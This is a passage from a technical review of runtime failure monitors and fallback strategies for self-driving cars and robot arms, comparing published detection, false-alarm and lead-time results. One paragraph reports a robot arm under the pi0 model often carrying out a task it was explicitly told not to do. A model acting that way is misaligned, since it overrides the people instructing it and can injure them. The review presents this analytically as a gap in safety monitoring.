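Research on predicting such failures during a drive goes back to SelfOracle, a monitor that Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020. It predicts misbehaviour from the reconstruction error of the sensor input.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared a reconstruction monitor inspired by SelfOracle with one that had learned from crashes. They ran Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, in the CARLA simulator, using the full system from simulated sensors to controls. EvoEye, the monitor that learned from crashes, takes the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software produced over the last five frames, or a quarter of a second, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds. The reconstruction monitor was an autoencoder that received the same messages but trained only on frames without collisions. A third,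 simpler monitor calculated the time to collision.

The tests covered a highway, where six other vehicles cut in, overtook or braked suddenly, and a junction, where five turned or crossed in front of the car. Cheng and colleagues set each threshold on separate drives so that about 5% of safe frames would raise an alarm. The table's counts of safe drives with a false alarm are calculated from the published precision and recall.

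| Situation and monitor | Dangerous frames caught | Crashes with an alarm | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, EvoEye | 49% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, reconstruction | 11% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Highway, time to collision | 0% | 0 of 25 | Not reported |
| Junction, EvoEye | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, reconstruction | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
| Junction, time to collision | 35% | 99 of 99 | 33 of 33 |

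EvoEye separated dangerous frames from safe ones better than the reconstruction monitor did, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.58 on the highway and 0.92 against 0.71 at the junction. This is good evidence that crash labels help when the test resembles the training drives, as it did here. It doesn't show which monitor would do better in situations other than these two.

False alarms are a serious problem for EvoEye. It raised at least one in 42 of the 50 safe highway drives, even though the highway drives lasted only about 22 seconds on average. Requiring three positive frames in a row reduced this only to 39 drives, which suggests that the false positives came in runs.

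Lowering the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% of safe frames had very different effects in the two situations. On the highway, EvoEye still raised false alarms in 30 of the 50 safe drives and missed four of the 25 crashes. At the junction, the number of safe drives with false alarms fell from 26 to four, but the number of missed crashes rose from one to 35. An operator could not choose a threshold from the frame-level figures alone.

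With the 5% target, EvoEye's median lead time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. At the junction, the time-to-collision monitor gave a median of 1.1 seconds. The reconstruction monitor gave 3.7 seconds but missed 17 crashes.

EvoEye's median highway lead time of 4.2 seconds may overstate how much useful warning it gives. EvoEye learned to predict collisions within 3 seconds, so the frame-level test counts any earlier alarm as false, and at least half of the first alarms came earlier than that. Some of these may have been useful warnings, but a monitor that raises false alarms in most safe drives will also raise some before a crash by chance. Cheng and colleagues make this criticism of the other monitors, and it also applies to EvoEye's highway result.

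They also used EvoEye's errors to choose further simulations. The method picks an earlier drive at random. It is more likely to try a slight variation of that drive if the monitor's errors on similar drives were large or uneven, and otherwise it tends to choose an entirely new one. After six hours of this, the monitor caught 56% of dangerous frames on the highway and 75% at the junction, compared with 43% and 70% after six hours of randomly chosen simulations. This supports using a monitor's weaknesses to choose tests before release, although the same procedure barely changed the autoencoder's performance.

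EvoEye had no connection to the brakes in these experiments, so they measure warnings and not crashes prevented.

### Time to respond

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the car's speed and how it responds. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², this is 225/12, or 18.75 metres. If the monitor needs a half-second detection window before it raises an alarm, the car travels another 7.5 metres first, for a total of 26.25 metres. If the road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the total is about 36 metres.

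If a stationary object blocks the lane, a warning 1.1 seconds before impact, the median for the time-to-collision monitor, leaves a car travelling at 15 m/s with 16.5 metres to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it would still hit the object at about 5 m/s. A warning 2.8 seconds before impact leaves 42 metres, enough to stop at either braking rate. The calculation is more complicated with moving traffic, because a car that brakes halfway through a junction may stop in the path of a vehicle it would otherwise have avoided.

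Slowing down is a reasonable first fallback when the alarm is uncertain. At 7.5 m/s, the car needs only about 8.4 metres to stop, including the half-second window, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose only a few seconds. A full stop gives more protection from whatever is in front, but it can block traffic or cause a rear-end collision, and the car can't finish its journey if the obstacle never moves.

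A backup planner can take the car around the obstacle, but it has to work in the same unfamiliar situation in which the main model failed. If the two share a perception system, neither will plan for a pedestrian that the system misses.

The car can also ask a remote operator for help. A person may recognise a strange scene immediately, but still has to receive the images, understand them and choose a response. If that takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres. Remote help is therefore better suited to getting a stopped car moving again than to preventing an imminent crash.

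### What fallbacks do to crashes and progress

*AutoAgent0* (2026) connects a runtime monitor to a fallback and measures both crashes and completed routes on Fail2Drive. The system, also called AutoAgent0, surrounds an existing driving model without retraining it:

1. A separate perception system uses a camera, lidar and radar to list the objects around the car.
2. A rule-based checker examines the paths that the main model proposes.
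3. If no path passes, a vision-language model (Anthropic's Opus 5 in the main tests) chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or changing lanes. Ordinary software turns the choice into candidate paths, which the checker examines too.
4. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes.

The checker gives each path the score

S = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

N is 0 if the path leads to a collision within a set time, D is 0 if it ends off the road, and P is 0 if it leaves too little time to avoid a pedestrian. A path fails if any of these is 0. T, E and L stand for time to collision, progress and lane keeping, and each ranges from 0 to 1. A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. If two of T, E and L are 0, it fails because its score can't exceed 5/12 (about 0.42).

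The collision check normally covers the next 1.5 seconds for vehicles and fixed objects, and the next 3 seconds for pedestrians. If the car's stopping time plus half a second is longer, the check covers that period instead. At 15 m/s, with the checker's assumed braking of 4 m/s², that is 4.25 seconds.

The alarm depends on the predicted result of a path and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the scene is. The table shows the results when the researchers added the parts one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2, with familiar and shifted routes combined.

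| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker, and braking after an alarm | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker and brakes alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully because it had no alternative to a rejected path. Correcting the perception system's missed and false detections improved both results. Adding recovery manoeuvres then raised the success rate by more than 9 percentage points, but collisions nearly tripled because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. An operator who cares most about avoiding crashes might prefer the version that only brakes.

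Success rose most on the shifted routes, from 52.7% to 81.0%, compared with a rise from 74.0% to 85.7% on the familiar routes. This is the strongest evidence from simulation here that a monitor and fallback can reduce failures in unfamiliar situations.

The paper reports that the fallback started 54 times per kilometre with braking only and 20 times per kilometre with recovery manoeuvres. Fail2Drive routes average 219 metres, so the lower rate is about four times per route. Most of these routes contain a hazard, so many of the interventions may have been justified, but the figures don't show how often the fallback would start in ordinary traffic. The paper reports no false-alarm rate or lead time.

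A separate test on 34 of the routes measured the effect of the checker's threshold. A route timed out if the car did not finish it within 180 simulated seconds.

| Threshold | Collisions per route | Routes timed out | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest setting prevented every collision but left the car stuck on a third of the routes. Both results need to be reported, because collision counts alone would make this setting look like the best choice and success rates alone would hide its safety benefit. The test used only 34 routes, too few to draw conclusions from small differences between neighbouring thresholds, but the results clearly show a trade-off between safety and progress.

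The paper also tests a monitor based on the main model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly the model spread its scores over its 32 best candidate paths. The monitor slowed the car after three uncertain updates in a row. With this monitor, success on 80 shifted routes fell from 52.5% to 32.5%. In one run with a pedestrian in the lane, the uncertainty didn't last for three updates, and the car hit the pedestrian.

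This result suggests that an uncertainty score should not control the brakes directly, but the comparison's rules favour AutoAgent0. A rival monitor's response took effect only if it scored higher than the main model's path on AutoAgent0's own formula. In a run with animals crossing the road, a monitor based on safe distances requested braking, but the car kept its original path because the request did not score higher. The rivals might have prevented more crashes if they had controlled the brakes directly. The comparison also included only one run per route.

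Part of AutoAgent0's gain may come from better sensing. SparseDriveV2 drives from six cameras, while the added perception system also has lidar, radar, and extra modules trained in CARLA to detect pedestrians and fixed obstacles. The experiments don't isolate the contribution of those modules.

The system also isn't ready to run in real time. CARLA paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of about 4.2 seconds. A real car at 15 m/s would cover 63 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't show that the system would protect a car during an equivalent delay on the road. A practical version would need to brake or hold a safe path while the model chose, then check that the manoeuvre still suited the scene.

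In a more photorealistic simulation called NavSafe-∞, the system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% and the rates of two weaker models by more than 30 percentage points each. The improvement is therefore not limited to CARLA. However, the ride became less comfortable. For SparseDriveV2, the share of driving that stayed within comfort limits fell from 93% to 76%.

### Monitoring the safety margin

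In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) go further in separating danger from unfamiliarity. They start with a small simulated controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, then change gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements were much less similar to those in training, yet the controller kept the pole upright, so a mismatch detector would have raised false alarms.

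They therefore propose predicting whether the system will break a stated safety rule. For a car, the rule might be to stay at least c metres from every obstacle. A second model takes the car's last five positions and motions and predicts the next five. If d is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, the predicted safety margin is

ρ̂ = d − c

If the predicted distance is 0.5 metres and the required distance is 0.3 metres, the predicted margin ρ̂ is 0.2 metres. This prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor allows for an error C and raises an alarm if ρ̂ is less than C. If recent errors justify setting C to 0.25 metres, a margin of 0.2 metres triggers an alarm.

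The monitor sets C by looking back at how much it overestimated recent margins. It takes a value that should cover a share 1 − δₜ of those errors, then adjusts δₜ after each new result:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. An error larger than C reduces δₜ by 0.0045, which increases the next allowance, while a smaller error raises δₜ by 0.0005. One large error therefore offsets the effect of nine small ones, which keeps the long-run rate of large errors near 10%.

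This method, adaptive conformal prediction, doesn't require new data to resemble the calibration data, but its guarantee covers only an average over time. In a run of 200 steps with these settings, it guarantees that C will be large enough at least 79.5% of the time. This minimum approaches 90% as runs get longer. The steps where C is too small can cluster where driving is hardest. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of the margin, not the share of crashes the monitor will catch.

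A larger allowance tends to produce more false alarms. To limit them, Lin and colleagues save the movements the model predicted badly, group similar ones, and train an additional prediction model for each group. The monitor then uses whichever model best fits the current movement.

The first test of the method used a simulated F1Tenth car (a small racing car) in a square corridor, with missing or noisy lidar measurements. In a second simulation, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track had to drive among up to five. The table shows the most severe version of each change. Lead time is in prediction steps, with a maximum of five.

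| Change and monitor | Violations caught | Correct alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing, plain prediction | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| With allowance and additional models | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy lidar, plain prediction | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| With adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| With allowance and additional models | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
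| Five other vehicles, plain prediction | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| With allowance and additional models | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The complete method caught nearly all the violations but raised more false alarms than plain prediction. When lidar rays were missing, most of the improvement came from the additional models, which had been trained on movements with the same fault. The first car to develop that fault would have only the adaptive allowance, which caught 56% of violations. So the method adapts well to a change that engineers have already recorded, but its guarantee doesn't mean it will detect crashes as well under a new one.

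The experiments also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car, the map and every obstacle. This rules out the errors that mismatch detectors in perception are meant to catch. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, the predicted safety margin doesn't account for that pedestrian. Such errors matter in practice, since replacing *AutoAgent0*'s perception with the simulator's ground truth raised success by about 7 points.

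Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with a mismatch detector in the two car studies. The two kinds of monitor could work together. If a mismatch detector warned that the list of obstacles might be unreliable, the car could use a larger safety margin.

### Whether a simulator resembles reality to the main model

None of these four papers compares its simulated results with those of a real vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. The claim that it is necessary seems doubtful for a model trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA simply because the graphics are unfamiliar.

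A mismatch detector can help to check for this problem. What matters is whether the simulated images resemble real ones to the main model, which may be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people and sensitive to ones they would never notice. The test could work as follows:

1. Engineers record real drives and recreate them in the simulator, with the same positions, traffic and weather.
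2. They run the main model on the real and simulated images and store its embeddings.
3. They fit a mismatch score to some of the real drives, then set a threshold that 5% of images from the other real drives exceed.
4. They count how many simulated images exceed the same threshold.

If about 5% of the simulated images do, the score shows no general difference between simulation and reality. If 60% do, most of the simulated images differ from the main model's training data, and the graphics may partly explain its simulated crashes. Engineers should repeat the count for each condition, since a simulator may reproduce dry daylight well but wet roads at night badly.

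A low count doesn't prove that the simulator is complete. A simulator that produced only empty, sunny roads could pass, because each of its images would resemble some real image. Engineers can detect what is missing by fitting the score to simulated images instead and counting the real images that exceed its threshold.

They also need to compare the main model's errors on real and simulated data, because its embeddings may have lost an important difference between the two. Suppose 1,000 real pedestrians have exact counterparts in the simulator, and the model misses 20 in each set. The error rates match, but if only two of the missed pedestrians are the same in both sets, the simulator is a poor guide to which situations cause failures.

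Some newer simulators learn from recordings instead of relying entirely on hand-built graphics. Gerstenecker and colleagues mention that reconstructing recorded scenes or using generative models such as Cosmos-Transfer can make simulation more realistic. A learned world model predicts the next sensor images from the current ones and the car's actions.

A world model has its own training distribution. Testing fallbacks requires actions such as braking hard on an empty road or steering towards a kerb. Drivers seldom do either, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of what happens next. The world model might generate a convincing video in which the car behind always stops in time, because its recordings contain no rear-end collisions. A detector that scored only the images could rate them as entirely familiar.

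Engineers should therefore score the scene and the action together, so that hard braking in dense traffic counts as unfamiliar even if each image looks ordinary. They should also track the score over time, because a world model bases later predictions on its own predicted images, and small errors can grow. If the mismatch score starts to rise after four seconds, the simulation is weak evidence about a crash at eight seconds.

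A simulator can produce images similar to real ones and still get the physics wrong, so the final check has to compare outcomes. Engineers can run the same manoeuvres with a car on a test track and in the simulator, then compare stopping distances, closest approaches, alarms and lead times. How closely the results must agree depends on the purpose. A simulator that predicts two false alarms an hour when the real car has 20 may still be good enough for choosing between two detectors if it ranks them correctly, but it would not be good enough for estimating how often the car will stop in traffic.

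## Evidence from robot experiments

A robot arm at a workbench is easier to test in the real world than a car, because most failed trials end with a dropped object instead of a crash. Researchers can let the arm fail hundreds of times and check whether a detector gave a warning before each failure. But these experiments mostly measure whether the robot finishes its task, which is a weak indicator of whether it would hurt anyone.

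### Why robot failures take time to appear

Many recent robot arms run a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, such as "pick up the marker and place it in the cup". It outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and plans again.

These models can attempt tasks that were not in their training data, but they often fail. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. A mismatch detector that raised an alarm at every new task would therefore stop many trials that would otherwise succeed.

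It is also hard to identify the frame at which a trial fails. An arm that misses a cup may pick it up on the next attempt, and an arm that freezes may start moving again. In one experiment, researchers rotated a rope about its own axis before a robot folded it. The first image looked ordinary, and the problem appeared only when the rope sprang back after the robot had put one end down.

Researchers usually label a whole trial as a success or a failure, depending on whether the robot finished within a time limit. The detector produces a new score at every planning step, and a successful trial counts as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point.

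Trial length can distort these tests. In LIBERO, a widely used simulator, a trial stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed trials run until time is up. A detector could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting seconds. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all simulated trials of a task at the length of the shortest one. In their physical tests, all trials of the same task ran for the same time.

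### Learning from earlier failures

SAFE, the detector that Gu and colleagues built, is a failure predictor that trains on several tasks at once, in the hope that failures on different tasks look alike inside the main model. It works as follows:

1. At each planning step t, SAFE takes the features from the main model's last layer and combines them into one embedding, eₜ.
2. A small network g and a function σ turn the embedding into a number between 0 and 1.
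3. SAFE adds up these numbers over the trial so far, which gives the score sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).
4. It raises an alarm if sₜ exceeds a threshold that changes during the trial. The threshold is the average score of successful calibration trials at that moment, plus a margin set by conformal calibration.

Training pushes the score up throughout failed trials and down throughout successful ones. Nobody has to mark the moment of failure, but the network also learns to give high scores to the early part of a failed trial, when nothing may have gone wrong yet.

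In the physical test, a Franka arm controlled by the π0-FAST model attempted 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each task, or 780 trials in total. They kept three tasks out of training and calibration, and repeated the experiment with five different random choices of tasks.

SAFE had an AUROC of 0.87 on new trials of familiar tasks and 0.64 on the three unseen tasks. A simpler method, which compared each embedding with its nearest neighbours among stored successes and failures, reached 0.80 and 0.60. Results on unseen tasks varied by about 0.06 between the random choices, so SAFE's lead of 0.04 there is weak evidence that it is the better method on unseen tasks. Scores based on the main model's uncertainty about its own output performed about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.46 and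 0.54.

SAFE did better in simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks across four combinations of model and simulator. The simulated failures may have been easier to recognise. With one model, the arm tended to move into strange positions outside the camera's view, and with another it often froze. Gu and colleagues suggest that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. If so, a developer can't assume that a detector trained on failures from one set of tasks will recognise failures on a new task.

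To measure lead time, people watched recordings of the failed trials and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. In one simulated test, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first planning step. The robot had barely moved by then, so SAFE was probably detecting tasks or starting scenes in which the main model tends to fail. Such a warning could still be useful because an operator could decide not to start the task.

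### Predicting failure from successes alone

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure predictor that learns only from successful trials, so failures don't have to be collected. The researchers tested it on models that each perform a single task. These models turn random noise into a plan step by step, so the same image can lead to different plans.

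FIPER combines two signals, the first of which is a mismatch score for the camera images. A network with fixed random weights converts each image embedding into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those lists for images from successful trials. The second network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar images, so the size of its error is used as the score.

The second signal measures how scattered the main model's plans are. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans for the same image, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell. If p is the share of plans in a cell, the score for one future moment is the entropy

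−Σ p log₂ p

Suppose half of 32 plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, and each group falls in one cell. The entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two cells are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. The variance would be large in the first case too, although a split between two good routes doesn't indicate a problem.

FIPER adds up each signal over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. Across five tasks, this rule caught 91% of failures and gave false alarms in 35% of successful trials. With the same kind of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but gave false alarms in 95% of successful trials.

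Two of the five tasks used physical robots, with ten successful trials for training and calibration and 20 test trials each. The other three were simulations, with 300 to 800 test trials each.

| Task | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum trial length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical) | 100% | 7% | 27% |
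| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 98% | 56% | 32% |

FIPER caught all ten failures in the physical rope test, but a detector that catches 74% of failures in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Römer and colleagues also chose the length of the time window and the type of threshold using results from the test trials, so FIPER would probably do somewhat worse on a new task.

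The alarms gave less warning than the percentages suggest. Chair trials could last up to 22 planning steps, so 27% corresponds to about the sixth step, but the average chair trial, including both successes and failures, lasted only eight steps.

The chair test also shows that a detector measuring only novelty can raise false alarms. One such detector, which compared image embeddings with clusters from successful trials, raised an alarm in every chair trial, including the successful ones. The chairs started in new positions, but the robot often succeeded anyway.

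VLA-FAIL, a detector by Seligmann and colleagues, also needs no examples of failures, but it avoids sampling many plans. It measures mismatch as a Mahalanobis distance in the main model's last layer. The model has a separate set of features for each future movement in a plan, and VLA-FAIL computes a distance for each set and takes the largest. It always starts this calculation from the same random noise, so the features change only when the robot's inputs do.

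The other signal compares each plan with the one before it. Suppose the robot plans ten positions, moves through five and then plans again. The last five positions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. VLA-FAIL measures the average disagreement between them and divides it by how far the new plan moves the gripper over those moments. If the plans differ by an average of 2 cm and the gripper moves 20 cm, the score is 0.1. If the gripper moves only 4 cm, as it might while inserting a part, the same disagreement gives a score of 0.5.

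Either signal can trigger the alarm, so VLA-FAIL has fewer misses but more false alarms than a rule that requires both. Conformal calibration on separate trials sets a fixed threshold for each signal. VLA-FAIL needs one pass over the main model's training data, which took about an hour for one task. After that, it lengthened each planning step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5, a larger model.

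The physical tests covered six tasks, with roughly 80 trials for each trained model. The main results use average precision. Here are four of the twelve combinations of task and model:

| Task and model | Disagreement between plans | Mahalanobis distance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
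| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The two signals detect different failures. Disagreement between plans worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The Mahalanobis distance tended to do better when the robot repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene.

Using both disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance isn't always better than using one, because a false alarm from either signal counts as a false alarm for the pair. Across the twelve combinations, disagreement alone had a higher average precision than the pair in five, a lower one in four and the same in three. The argument for using both is that developers can't easily tell beforehand which signal a task will need, and that the Mahalanobis distance often gives an earlier warning.

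Seligmann and colleagues also measured how late the alarms came, averaged over levels of precision, on a scale from 0 (immediately) to 1 (never). With π0.5 as the main model, the combined detector scored 0.10 on a task called Stack T but 0.49 on one called Cups. An operator using the same main model could therefore get an early warning on one task and a late or missing one on another.

### When deployment differs from calibration

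Conformal calibration limits false alarms only if new successful trials resemble the calibration trials. On unseen tasks, SAFE exceeded its target false-alarm rate in three of five test set-ups, including the physical arm. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the calibration and test tasks.

FIPER's results show a similar gap. The threshold behind its best results has no guarantee, because it limits false alarms separately at each moment. If a successful trial had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 20 independent moments, it would have a 64% chance of crossing at least once. (Real moments are correlated, which lowers the figure.)

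Römer and colleagues also tried a threshold that conformal theory does cover. Across target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the detector still raised false alarms in an average of 16% of successful trials, and it now missed an average of 28% of failures. The test trials included altered scenes that the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also reused the same successful trials for training and calibration. Ten calibration trials can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%, unless the detector never raises an alarm.

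Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to reduce this gap by adding distracting objects, altering backgrounds or rewording the instruction, then running the main model again and recording whether it succeeded. Their method, also called SAFECAST, uses the same kind of detector as SAFE but adds these trials to the detector's training data, calibration data or both.

The physical tests used a Franka arm for pick-and-place tasks, with π0 or π0-FAST as the main model. The test scenes contained larger changes than the training scenes, such as new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm. For π0, the original data had 44 trials for training and 42 for calibration, and the altered scenes added 32 for training and 30 for calibration.

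The table shows F1 scores on the physical arm, averaged over nine target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that were correct and recall R is the share of failures caught.

| Where the altered scenes were used | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (SAFE) | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
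| Training and calibration | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| No detector: always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The altered scenes clearly helped, but none of the π0 detectors beat the F1 of 0.73 in the last row, which comes from predicting failure in every trial. If a share f of trials fail, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 2f/(1 + f), so a score of 0.73 means that about 58% of the π0 trials failed. Stopping every trial scores well when failures are this common. Failing to beat it is a poor result for a safety monitor, although the detectors may still be more useful than stopping every trial, because F1 does not count successful trials that were allowed to continue.

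The averages also include target false-alarm rates that no operator would choose, such as 90% of successful trials. At a target of 10%, SAFE's F1 with π0 was 0.17. Random alarms would be correct 58% of the time. If SAFE's alarms were correct at least that often, it caught only about one failure in ten. Adding altered scenes to both training and calibration raised the F1 to 0.30, and adding them to training alone raised it to 0.45.

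A change of scene can make a threshold too sensitive or not sensitive enough. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the detector often raised too many false alarms on new tasks. It missed most failures with π0 in altered scenes. An operator who sees few alarms after moving a robot to a new room therefore can't conclude that the robot is doing well.

Moving the threshold also helps only a little. For π0, adding altered scenes only to the calibration data raised the average F1 by 0.04. If failures and successes get similar scores, any threshold will misclassify some of them. Adding difficult but successful trials can increase missed failures, because their high scores tend to push the threshold up. In simulation with the OpenVLA model, at a target false-alarm rate of 2%, this kind of calibration reduced the F1 from 0.84 to 0.73.

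More variety did not always help. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues found that altering both images and instructions gave a higher F1 than altering either alone. But for π0, a second measure, which tracks how well the scores separate failures from successes, was lower with both altered (0.28) than with only images altered (0.47). Adding further changes, such as new lighting and table textures, generally made the detectors worse. Developers therefore need to test whether each kind of altered scene helps. The method also doesn't restore the conformal guarantee for changes that developers didn't include.

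A detector trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on altered physical scenes had an average F1 of 0.52 on the physical arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of physical trials. Simulation may therefore be useful for learning the detector's score, as long as the threshold is calibrated on physical trials.

### Physical trials and simulated ones

The four detectors' results use different measures, so they can be compared only within each row of this table.

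| Detector and measure | Physical trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, AUROC on unseen tasks | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| FIPER, failures caught | 100% | 75–98% |
| FIPER, false alarms | 7–30% | 38–56% |
| VLA-FAIL with X-VLA, average precision | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VLA-FAIL with π0.5, average precision | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SAFECAST with π0, F1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

SAFE and SAFECAST did worse on physical robots than in simulation, FIPER did better, and VLA-FAIL did about the same. The tasks and the share of failures also differed between the simulated and physical tests, so these results don't isolate the effect of simulation. They do show that a developer can't estimate real-world performance by subtracting a standard amount from a simulated result, and needs to test on the physical robot as well.

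### From an alarm to a safe action

The experiments on all four detectors counted alarms but did not measure whether those alarms prevented failures. Gu and colleagues, for example, let every trial run to its end, so their results don't show whether a person could have taken over in time, or whether the robot would have dropped what it was holding if it had stopped.

Two related systems, AESOP and FORTRESS, combine a detector with a method for choosing a fallback. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues described AESOP in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). A fast detector compares an embedding of the current scene with embeddings from normal operation. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model assesses whether the difference matters and which of several prepared fallbacks would suit it. Meanwhile, the motion planner keeps the robot on a path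 from which it can still carry out those fallbacks.

That last step matters because a real robot keeps moving while the language model works, whereas AutoAgent0's simulator is paused. A drone flying at 5 metres a second would cover 15 metres in the three seconds a language model might need. If the drone would lose the chance to land on a nearby roof after 10 metres, it has to slow down or turn as soon as the detector raises the alarm, before it is clear whether the roof is the right choice.

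FORTRESS does its slow reasoning during normal operation, using models that interpret images and text to predict what could go wrong and identify safe places to go. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner finds a route to one of those places and avoids areas that the models classify as unsafe. The tests included a physical quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Flights like these can show that the whole sequence runs fast enough on a real machine. They provide less evidence of how often the system would prevent an accident, since a fallback never starts if the detector misses the problem.

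### Task failure is not the same as injury

A trial in these experiments fails if the robot doesn't complete its instruction in time. One of the 13 tasks for SAFE was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the arm never grips the knife, the trial is a failure, even though nobody is in danger. But the trial is a success if the arm swings the knife past someone's hand before putting it on the plate, so training on these labels wouldn't teach a detector to raise an alarm.

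Some task failures could still injure someone nearby, such as an arm dropping a heavy lid or starting to move erratically. VLA-FAIL's comparison of successive plans is designed to detect erratic movement. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about one route to injury, but they don't show what share of injuries would happen that way.

Confident mistakes are more worrying. Seligmann and colleagues point out that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may look entirely normal. This is a realistic problem. When Rajaprakash and colleagues told a simulated robot arm controlled by π0 not to do its usual task, its success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%. The arm evidently often went ahead anyway. If a person says "don't close the drawer" because their fingers are in it, the detector is likely to accept a smooth and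 familiar closing movement.

There is also little time to react. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels about 7 cm during one of X-VLA's 139-millisecond planning steps, and detectors that combine scores over several steps can take longer to react. Protection against contact therefore has to come from faster and simpler measures, such as the force and speed limits that robot standards address. The right fallback also depends on where the person is. Stopping is usually sensible, but an arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand may keep pressing.

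Römer and colleagues suggest that raising an alarm when either of FIPER's signals is triggered may be preferable where failures could endanger people, even though this causes many unnecessary stops. They also say that FIPER's accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots around people can't rely solely on VLA-FAIL's predictions for safety.

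Finally, there are far too few trials to measure rare injuries. Even if someone had stood beside the arm in all 780 of the physical trials for SAFE and never been hurt, the injury rate could still be as high as about one in 260 trials, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that performed 100 tasks a day would hurt someone roughly every three days.

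## Evidence from deployed robotaxis

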